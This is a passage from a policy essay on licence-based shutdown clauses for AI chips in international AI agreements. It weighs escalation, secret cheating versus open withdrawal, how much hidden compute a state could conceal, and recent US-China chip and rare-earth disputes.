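Each step gives the state a warning and some time to prepare for the next. In the example with three cuts, suppose the state uses that time to find other chips, so that it would lose 9 instead of 15 in a full shutdown. The last cut then adds an expected loss of about 0.5 instead of 2.3. The total expected loss falls to 5.5, which is less than the 6 the state gains by leaving, so the threat doesn't deter it.

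American export controls on AI chips suggest that such preparations can outlast the restriction. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive for technological self-reliance. By the time the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, the sale no longer fit what the Chinese government wanted. In September 2025 Chinese regulators were again telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complains that China did not even want the chips in a later offer. A key-holder could likewise restore a licence in a day without restoring the other government's trust in licences.

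A small step can also provoke a large response. In late September 2025, when relations between the United States and China seemed to have settled, the US Commerce Department made what Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* calls an "obscure rule change". It greatly widened the reach of the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not freely supply. On 9 October China responded with new export controls on rare earth minerals, and markets fell sharply. Kahn had warned that a conflict can spread to new areas as well as intensify, and this dispute about technology spread within about two weeks to raw materials used by much of the world's industry.

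The two governments did de-escalate, reaching a truce at a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had eased some controls on AI chips and China had suspended its mineral controls until November 2026, as DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, think this stability depended on mutual vulnerability rather than accommodation. This gives some support to the view that two sides who can hurt each other will stop escalating when they have the chance. Some tension remained, though. The American restrictions of November 2026 on using chips through overseas data centers were aimed at China, according to Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*.

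Trade restrictions usually take weeks or months to cause harm, which gives leaders time to meet. Chip licences could expire within days, so a similar cycle of retaliation might be harder to interrupt.

### Thirty days cut to seven

Suppose that on 1 March a state gives three months' notice of withdrawal. Its chips run on 30-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over the month. The key-holders announce that future renewals will last seven days.

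By 31 March every chip has a seven-day licence, but none has stopped, and the state's data centers are doing as much work as before. If the state leaves on 1 June and the key-holders then refuse to sign new licences, its last chips will stop by 8 June. With 30-day licences, some would have run until about 1 July.

The key-holders see this as a modest precaution. It respects the state's rights as a member until the day the state leaves, takes away about three weeks of computing that the state was never entitled to, and gives both sides three months to talk. If the state changes its mind, the key-holders can go back to 30-day licences at the next renewal.

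The state's leaders also notice that they would now have a week between a refusal and a complete stop, whereas in February they would have had up to a month. Nobody has explained why the key-holders need to be able to act so quickly, and a government planning a surprise would want shorter licences.

Then, on 20 April, a damaged cable blocks all renewals for three days. Because the licences last seven days, 43 percent of the chips stop, compared with about 10 percent if they had lasted 30 days. The engineers may suspect the cable, but the government has worried about a shutdown for seven weeks and may think this one is deliberate because it comes during a quarrel. It might respond by refusing to sign the other side's licences or by asking for a large stock of spare ones. The key-holders could easily mistake that request for preparations to race.

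Both governments would be reasoning sensibly from what they knew. The outcome depends a good deal on details that the treaty could settle in advance. If the treaty automatically shortened licences to seven days after any notice of withdrawal, the state would have known this before it gave notice and could have inferred nothing about the key-holders' plans from the cut. A three-day grace period would have kept every chip running until the cable was repaired. A full shutdown would then take ten days instead of seven, which seems a small drawback.

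If the agreement included a mutual veto, the state might insist on giving the key-holders seven-day licences too. Neither side would lose any computing, and the reply would be hard to call unfair. But each side could then shut down the other's chips within a week, and a damaged cable on either side could start the same crisis.

### Pressure to join and pressure not to leave

Restrictions could also push a state to sign an agreement in the first place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI if it would be stuck permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", in effect a squeeze on trade, to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

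Throttling chips to press China to join differs from a shutdown clause because China has promised nothing yet, so joining under threat would be a new concession to a rival. If Drezner is right about adversaries, throttling would meet more resistance than a penalty for withdrawal. It also has no obvious starting point, because someone has to decide when a country has taken too long to sign, whereas a notice of withdrawal is dated.

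A deal reached through throttling might also be fragile. Suppose membership is worth 10 to China and staying out is worth 12. If throttling cut the value of staying out to 9, China would join. If the United States then lifted the restrictions, as it would presumably have to promise, leaving would be worth 12 again and only a new threat would keep China in. If the United States instead made membership worth 13, perhaps by sharing access to advanced models, China would join and have no reason to leave. Goldstein and Salib's premise partly supports raising the value of membership, since a deal would be worth more to China if it did not leave China in second place.

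The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an understanding between the United States and China depends on mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Throttling and benefit-sharing can both create that self-interest, but throttling could reduce China's purchases of American chips. If a future agreement relied on licensed chips and China had already replaced them, the United States would have less to withhold.

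The pressure needed also depends on how far behind China is. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down overestimate what China can do. If so, the United States could safely begin with an offer, such as a limited slowdown of its own, and make threats only if China refused to match it.

### Which steps look safest

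A written warning, followed by shorter licences under a rule that the treaty set in advance, looks like the safest way to begin. Neither step takes away any computing power, and the key-holders can reverse both within a month. The TIES finding that clear threats worked better is a reason to make the warning precise. In the survey experiment by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, a near miss provoked people less than a collision. If governments react in a similar way, a step that inflicts no loss should provoke less anger than one that does. The licences would still need a grace period, and probably a minimum length of about a week.

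If those steps failed, halting the chips used for research seems better than slowing them down. A halt stops the disputed work, spares most civilians and is hard to mistake for a technical fault. But it requires a way to distinguish research from other uses, either through the chips themselves or through inspectors, and nobody has finished the engineering for this. If that proves impossible, limiting the links between chips would be the best substitute against large training runs, but a poor one against research that relies on existing models.

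Slowing the chips looks like the worst of the partial steps. A slowdown is easy to mistake for a fault, it harms civilian services, and the state can shield the forbidden project from it. It might still be useful for a few days as a demonstration if the key-holders announced its date and size beforehand.

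## Whether a shutdown threat turns open withdrawal into secret cheating

Key-holders can warn a state, shorten its licences or halt its research chips only if they know it is leaving or breaking the rules. A dissatisfied government could avoid all of these steps by staying in the agreement, renewing its licences, and secretly doing the forbidden work at a site that inspectors do not know about. Critics of shutdown clauses think more governments would do this as the penalty for leaving grew.

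The other members would usually prefer an open departure to secret cheating, since leaving openly gives them months to respond. Suppose secret cheating does them twice as much harm as leaving does. A shutdown threat then helps them only if fewer than half of the states it deters from leaving secretly cheat instead.

### Leaving, cheating and complying compared

Adding secret cheating as an option in the earlier hostage example shows when a state would choose to cheat. Complying is worth 10 to the state, and leaving is worth 16 minus X, the value of the chips that the key-holders then shut down. X is at most 15, the value of all the state's chips.

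Suppose a secret project is worth 14 if nobody discovers it, which is less than 16 because the project has to stay small. If the other members do discover it, they shut down the same chips as they would after a withdrawal. The state then gets 13 − X, because it has also lost their trust. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth

14 × (1 − d) + (13 − X) × d = 14 − d × (1 + X).

| Exit cost (X) | Comply | Leave openly | Cheat, 20% chance of detection | Cheat, 60% chance of detection | Best choice at 20% | Best choice at 60% |
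|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 13.8 | 13.4 | Leave | Leave |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 13.2 | 11.6 | Cheat, narrowly | Leave |
| 7.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 8.9 | Cheat | Comply |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 10.8 | 4.4 | Cheat | Comply |

Without an exit cost, the state leaves openly. With an exit cost of 3, it still doesn't comply, but it cheats instead of leaving if detection is poor. At the two higher exit costs, the state never leaves, and whether it complies or cheats depends on the chance of detection.

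Supporters of a shutdown clause can point out that a bigger shutdown also does more harm to a state caught cheating. The chance of detection must exceed 47 percent to deter cheating when X is 7.5, but only 25 percent when X is 15.

But this assumes that key-holders punish a state caught cheating as reliably as they punish one that gives notice, even though governments can dispute the evidence of cheating. If the key-holders shut down the chips of only half the states caught cheating, the chance of detection needed when X is 15 rises from 25 to 47 percent. A treaty that punished withdrawal automatically but cheating only after a debate would therefore favour cheating over open withdrawal.

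### Why treaties let states leave

Most modern treaties give states a lawful way to withdraw, and states use it more often than many lawyers had assumed. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year.

Helfer asks why a government would leave a treaty openly if it could cheat secretly with little risk of discovery. One reason is that a state that follows the exit procedure is acting legally, so the other members cannot impose the treaty's penalties for violations or break their own obligations in return. The state also usually does less damage to its reputation, and it can use the threat of leaving to bargain for changes. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, both United Nations agencies, to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

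A shutdown clause would remove much of this advantage, because a state that left lawfully would suffer the treaty's heaviest penalty.

Helfer calls easy exit a "safety valve" for states that would otherwise become "habitual rule violators". Easy exit also encourages states to join and to accept stricter rules, because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But if leaving is too easy, states may quit whenever compliance is inconvenient, and others will hesitate to invest in an agreement that may not last. States may refuse to join an agreement that is too hard to leave, or many may break its rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

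Unexpected costs seem especially likely with AI. Finke expects governments' views of its risks and benefits to change faster than in other policy areas, and warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. But if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). The draft by Scher and colleagues is far more demanding. During its twelve-month notice period, the departing state would have to hand over its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could start a race.

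Permanent loss of the chips could also discourage a state from rejoining the agreement. Helfer describes how the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around the 1950s and rejoined within a few years. A state that rejoined an AI agreement could have its chips running again within days if they lacked only a licence, but it would have much less to gain by returning if it had destroyed them.

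This evidence does not prove that easy exit prevents cheating. Helfer's count covers withdrawals, and nobody can count any secret violations they replaced. Some treaties with easy exits have poor compliance. A state can leave the Paris Agreement on climate change with a year's notice, and only the United States has done so. Yet Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the national climate plans due that February. States may stay in a treaty they are not obeying because membership still brings benefits or spares them criticism.

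A treaty could also give a dissatisfied state some relief without requiring it to leave. Helfer expects withdrawals to be rarer where a treaty excuses noncompliance after circumstances have fundamentally changed. An AI agreement could include such an escape clause. For example, if a country outside the agreement began a large training run, a member could ask to suspend one limit for six months while inspectors monitored the member's activities. The other members would have to accept some extra AI development, but they would know where it was happening.

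### North Korea cheated before it left

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* reports that it did so after being caught doing undeclared work with plutonium. It suspended its decision in June, just before the withdrawal was due to take effect. It completed the withdrawal in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret work to enrich uranium, and has since tested several nuclear weapons.

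North Korea therefore twice cheated first and left the treaty after the cheating was discovered. Ford says that China kept the UN Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until North Korea's first nuclear test, three years later. Leaving the treaty carried little penalty, so fear of one cannot be the main reason North Korea cheated. It may have preferred to prepare its weapons before anyone had a reason to stop it.

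The case shows how a cheat can withdraw from an agreement once inspectors become a problem. A shutdown clause could make withdrawal less useful to an AI developer, because one that left after being caught would lose the use of its licensed chips. But the clause might also lead a cheat to hide more carefully and for longer.

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still disagree about whether North Korea legally withdrew. To avoid settling the matter, officials at treaty conferences kept its nameplate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying or discarding it. An AI treaty would need a clearer rule for a state that gives notice of withdrawal after inspectors have found a violation. Otherwise the state could claim to be a member or a former member, depending on which would be treated more leniently.

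### A lighter penalty for leaving honestly

Several governments have proposed rules for such cases. France wanted violators to remain accountable after they withdrew, and the United States and South Korea wanted every country to stop nuclear cooperation with a state that left. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of nuclear safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed that the Security Council declare in advance that any withdrawal threatens international peace. A narrower version would apply only if the agency had first found the state in violation.

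Ford thinks withdrawal should be costly in almost every case, but objects to blocking it altogether. A democracy that had lost its allies and faced invasion might have a sound reason to leave. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have opposed restrictions on withdrawal even when they would apply only to violators. In 2009 the Security Council only encouraged suppliers to recover nuclear material from states that left.

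An AI agreement could likewise impose a smaller shutdown on a state that had complied until it left. For example, the key-holders might halt its research chips but keep signing licences for the rest. Suppose this lowered the exit cost from 15 to 4, while a state caught cheating still lost everything. Leaving would then be worth 12. With a 20 percent chance of detection, cheating would be worth 10.8, so the state would leave openly.

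With a 60 percent chance of detection, the lighter penalty would be a mistake, because the state would leave, whereas the heavier one would have kept it in the agreement. In this example, no penalty for leaving makes the state comply unless the chance of detection is at least 25 percent. Below that level, a heavy penalty only leads the state to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. The penalty for leaving should therefore depend on how well inspectors can find hidden chips.

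### How much compute a state could hide

The best public evidence comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who ask how small a data center must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. They draw on a census by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had identified the facilities that housed about 3 million (15 percent) and the companies that owned 15.7 million (78 percent).

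The 15 percent figure understates what can be detected, since Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. The ownership figure is more encouraging, but you can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

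Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Sites this large need noticeably more cooling equipment than is normal for buildings of their size. Below 10 megawatts, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, an automated classifier found every site in the sample above that level and missed all four below it.

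Electricity records can help detect cheating, but many legitimate businesses also use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts within a few years. Visiting every data center above 0.1 megawatts would be a much larger task, and would still miss sites that aren't labelled as data centers.

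These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one small public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether such a site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on the operations in a training run. The limit is 10^24 in MIRI's proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every H100 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

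| H100s at the site | Chance of discovery without concealment | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | High | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very high | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site too small for satellites to find could break MIRI's limit in a month. Breaking a limit of 10^27 within a year would require a site that is hard to conceal. The strictest agreements are therefore the easiest to violate in secret, and also the most likely to leave members dissatisfied.

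A looser limit would be easy to enforce only at first, because the parties would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden compute is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as limits fall. Controlling chips inside monitored sites and tracking newly made ones would remain feasible for longer, because inspectors already know those chips exist.

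MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is more than 600 times smaller than the clusters that satellites reliably find. One reason to set it so low is that running an existing model takes relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. If the model can do forbidden research, inspectors must monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody is using it for that purpose.

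### People who might reveal a secret project

A cheating government may be exposed by its own staff, as well as by satellites and power records. Scher and colleagues propose letting people report violations anonymously, protecting them from retaliation, and offering them and their families asylum. If each person who knows about a secret project had, say, a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63 percent with 200 people and about 10 percent with 20.

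A small project would also be harder to discover through reports from staff, and a project that used AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people. The threat of shutdown could also affect whether staff report a project. An engineer might be more willing to report one that seemed dangerous to everyone, but less willing if the report could stop the chips that the country's hospitals and banks depended on.

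After a credible report, members could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under MIRI's draft, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the governing council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, though blocking the inspection would itself look suspicious.

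### Whether a state could make its own chips in secret

A hidden data center would be more worrying if a state could also make the chips for it in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this is not currently possible for frontier AI chips, because the factories are too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

The supply chain has several other bottlenecks. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts. A state would have to reproduce much of this supply chain in secret, or divert equipment and parts from companies that inspectors were watching.

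This could change if forbidden work required much less compute. A state might then manage with fewer or less advanced chips, which a smaller and simpler factory could make. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory to remain easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so hidden data centers would become a problem first. Tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips would help prevent states from building secret factories.

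For now, a cheating state would have to use existing chips. It could omit some from its declaration when it joined the agreement, or divert some later. Aarne and Petrie think a census based on chip makers' records could find the great majority of chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them. But a government might make companies falsify their records, so a census could never prove that no secret state data center exists.

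### Missing chips

Even an honest state will lose track of some chips, because chips fail, get lost in transit or disappear when a company closes. If a state with two million chips cannot account for 1 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be enough to fill two sites of the smallest size that satellites can detect. Even if the state is telling the truth, it cannot prove that the missing chips are not running somewhere.

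If chips need operating licences to run, the key-holders can stop signing licences for any that go missing. This disables chips that a state is hiding, without harming an honest state, which didn't have the missing chips anyway.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests this response for chips that a random inspection finds missing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends licences for chips sold to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely. Aarne and Petrie also propose that owners send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken.

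Key-holders must first notice that a chip is missing. Inspectors can check that a site has the right chips only if they have a record of which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends recording each change of owner and holding the last recorded owner responsible if a chip disappears.

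With a good record, inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the state has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling, like satellites, therefore works well against large diversions and poorly against small ones.

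Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and misleading inspectors about where the equipment was. They recommend checking that the equipment works and suggest asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data center's power use with what its declared chips should need, which could reveal undeclared chips at a known site.

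Licences could thus make cheating harder even as the threat of shutdown makes it more tempting. Which effect is stronger would probably change over time. In the first years of an agreement, while most chips still ran without licences, a shutdown would do a departing state relatively little harm, perhaps the 3 in the second row of the payoff table, and the state could build a secret site from chips that nobody could switch off. This combination is the most likely to produce cheating. As licensed chips replaced the older ones, a hidden site would become harder to supply, unless the state found a way to defeat the locks.

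The parties might want to use licences to disable missing chips without also threatening states that leave. The treaty could limit refusals to chips that inspectors cannot find, but whoever issues the licences would still be able to refuse them for other chips. Longer licences would make that power less alarming. If licences lasted a year and renewals were spread evenly, a state refused all renewals would still have half its chips running after six months. But a chip diverted to a secret site would also keep running for about six months on average, compared with about 15 days under 30-day licences.

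## Whether states would strip out controllable chips first

A government that dislikes depending on foreign licences can buy or make other chips and install them openly, rather than in a secret data center, until shutting down its licensed chips would do little harm. This would take years. The closest real example is China's treatment of American chips since 2025, although those chips have no known off-switch.

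### Hubs that let a state watch and cut off others

The best-known account of why states fear this sort of dependence comes from two political scientists. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, treat the world economy as a set of networks, made up of nodes (such as banks) and the ties between them. New members usually connect to nodes that already have many ties, since a bank wants to join the payment system that other banks use. A few nodes therefore become hubs. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with legal authority over one can use it in two ways:

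- It can collect the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.
- It can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Weaponized interdependence means using a hub to monitor those who depend on it, or to cut them off, in order to coerce them. A government also needs suitable laws and agencies at home to do this. The United States and its European allies could both monitor and block users of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. American agencies could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had no legal power to make internet companies cut other countries off. Oil is harder to weaponize because buyers can turn to many sellers.

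A licensing system for AI chips would deliberately create a hub. The key-holder would learn something about how much a chip was running from each licence request, and would cut the chip off by refusing one. A verification-only agreement would keep the monitoring but give up the power to cut chips off. Farrell and Newman's cases suggest that this difference matters, because most of their examples of states looking for a way out of a network involve cutting someone off or threatening to, although Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance also caused an uproar.

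### How the lever wears out

Farrell and Newman expect targeted states to respond, perhaps by isolating themselves from the network, finding a hub of their own to use against the others, or helping to build a new network. A state will stay only while the benefits exceed the costs. The United States' decision in 2018 to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. When Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on" and warned that more countries were looking for alternatives to the dollar.

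Farrell and Newman think America's allies in Western Europe could do more damage by leaving than its rivals could, because the allies control important nodes or could credibly set up alternatives. Chips have a similar weak point in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If a key-holder frightened the Dutch, it might help create a rival supply chain.

Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* predicts that China's leverage will weaken the more China uses it. BMW and Renault, for example, already sell electric cars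 whose motors contain no rare earths.

This kind of leverage can last a long time, however. China sharply cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, which gave every buyer a reason to look elsewhere, but it still had most of the world's refining capacity fifteen years later. Substitutes existed, but they cost more, and few companies wanted to pay extra once the crisis had passed. Controllable chips may be replaced sooner because governments are willing to pay for alternatives.

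### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to meet American export rules. On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government let Nvidia resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and supply evidence. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2025), the regulator said that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

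Neither point shows that the H20 contained a switch. Ansari's later survey rated remote shutdown by not renewing a chip's licence as still needing research and development. Fortune (2025) reported that an Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company's chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

NVIDIA went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that chips should never have such controls. The post cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip for which the government would have kept spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the spare keys undermined users' trust. The post also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

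Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a buyer can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden functions. The denial also covered only chips Nvidia had already made, while Congress was considering a bill that would require location checks on future ones. ChinaFile reported that by September 2025, Chinese regulators were again telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

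On 8 December 2025 President Trump then announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, with officials reviewing each application separately. The chips would first have to enter the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably face a 25 percent tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Sending the chips through an American laboratory probably didn't reassure anyone who was worried about backdoors.

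Chinese purchases of American chips stalled during 2026 even though Washington had approved them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published that December, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance.

### Washington restricts rented chips

Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power. Until November 2026, American rules let them rent top Nvidia chips by the hour in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. Washington had begun to narrow this route in May with guidance that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas units, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). By early November, Nvidia was also limiting rentals by setting its cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers, Downing (2026)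 reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a much broader rule. Stan (2026) sets out its terms in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*:

1. Suppliers need a licence for any data center, anywhere, that serves companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", an official measure of computing power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them.
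2. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
3. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.
4. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The rule appeared in the official register on 19 November, so the 90 days end on 17 February 2027.

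The rule is the closest any government has yet come to remotely shutting down another country's AI compute. It needs no special hardware, because the owner of a rented chip can stop serving the customer. It also has features that designers of a shutdown clause might want, including three months' warning and an exemption for some commercial services.

The effects began well before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A licence requirement can therefore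 remove future computing power long before anyone refuses a licence, because lenders and suppliers act without waiting for the decision.

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November and asked for talks. It accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries, and said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

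### Fear of a switch or industrial policy

The order of events suggests that China would have tried to replace American chips even if nobody had mentioned an off-switch. Its Made in China 2025 plan, which called for more domestically made chips, dates from 2015. The ZTE decision came in 2018 and the broad American export controls in October 2022. The regulator did not warn about remote shutdown until 2025.

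Companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Chinese AI developers rented large numbers of chips abroad, where Washington could cut them off with a rule alone. They would have avoided this if their main fear had been a remote shutdown by a foreign government. They also bought smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and Downing reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. People rarely pay that much for equipment they expect a rival government to turn off.

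The regulator's concern could still have been sincere, because a government has to worry about a crisis ten years away, while a company needs to finish its next model. The suspicion also gave officials a security reason to discourage purchases that their industrial policy already opposed. Most plausibly, officials discouraged the purchases mainly because of industrial policy and the earlier export controls, and fear of a remote shutdown made the policy easier to justify and harder to reverse.

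This weakens the H20 affair as evidence that shutdown threats cause purges. But if China replaces American chips for its own reasons, a supplier's shutdown switch will lose its leverage over time, even if nobody ever uses it. The November rule may speed this up, since SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may move their training back to China and use overseas data centers only to run finished models.

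### Rare earths and mutual restraint

Supporters of a mutual veto would expect two states to restrain themselves once each can hurt the other. The rare earth dispute is a fair test of that expectation. After China announced new controls in October 2025, Henry Farrell said the two countries were "in a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence". They reached a truce within a month, and Trump offered China the H200 chip less than six weeks later.

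Despite the truce, the United States tightened its chip rules in May 2026 and again in November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that Trump often makes such moves ahead of meetings with Beijing. Pressure at home also explains the timing, because the Commerce Department was facing accusations of ignoring chip smuggling.

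But the dispute stayed limited. China made its countermeasures conditional. At the summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to maintain the trade truce, due to expire in January, and to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

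In September 2025, the United States provoked China by extending export controls to the affiliates of listed companies. Washington suspended that rule as part of the thaw. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that the Commerce Department extended the suspension. This decision looks especially like restraint, because it avoided repeating a step that had already set off a damaging response. But the United States also took a different step, whose consequences it did not yet know.

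Mutual leverage seems to have limited escalation here, but it did not stop each side from testing how far it could go. A mutual veto over chips might produce the same pattern, with neither bloc ordering a full shutdown and both using smaller restrictions. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to tight controls. This test of mutual leverage is unfinished, since data centers do not have to cut off unlicensed Chinese customers until February.

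The United States and China are each trying to end their dependence on the other. The United States has strong reason to find other sources of rare earths, and China is trying to make its own chips. If one succeeds much sooner, only the other will still be restrained.

### How long a purge would take

Cloud companies commonly write off their servers over five or six years. Suppose a state has 100 units of compute, all on licensed chips that last five years, and 20 units retire each year. If the state stops buying licensed chips, it will have 40 units of licensed compute left after three years.

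In the earlier hostage example, the state loses 15 if all its chips are shut down and gains an extra 6 by leaving the agreement. Once only 40 controllable units remain, a shutdown would take away just 6, so the threat no longer deters the state, and it can leave without removing the rest. It would reach this point in about 22 months if chips lasted three years, or almost five years if they lasted eight. Fast replacement would help licensed chips spread at the start of an agreement, but would later let a determined state get rid of them just as quickly.

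A state in a hurry would need a stockpile of 60 units of unlicensed compute, ready to install, to limit its loss to 6 on the day its licences stopped. If its fleet consisted of a million H100s, the stockpile would be 600,000 chips and would cost nearly $19 billion at the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, which a great power could afford.

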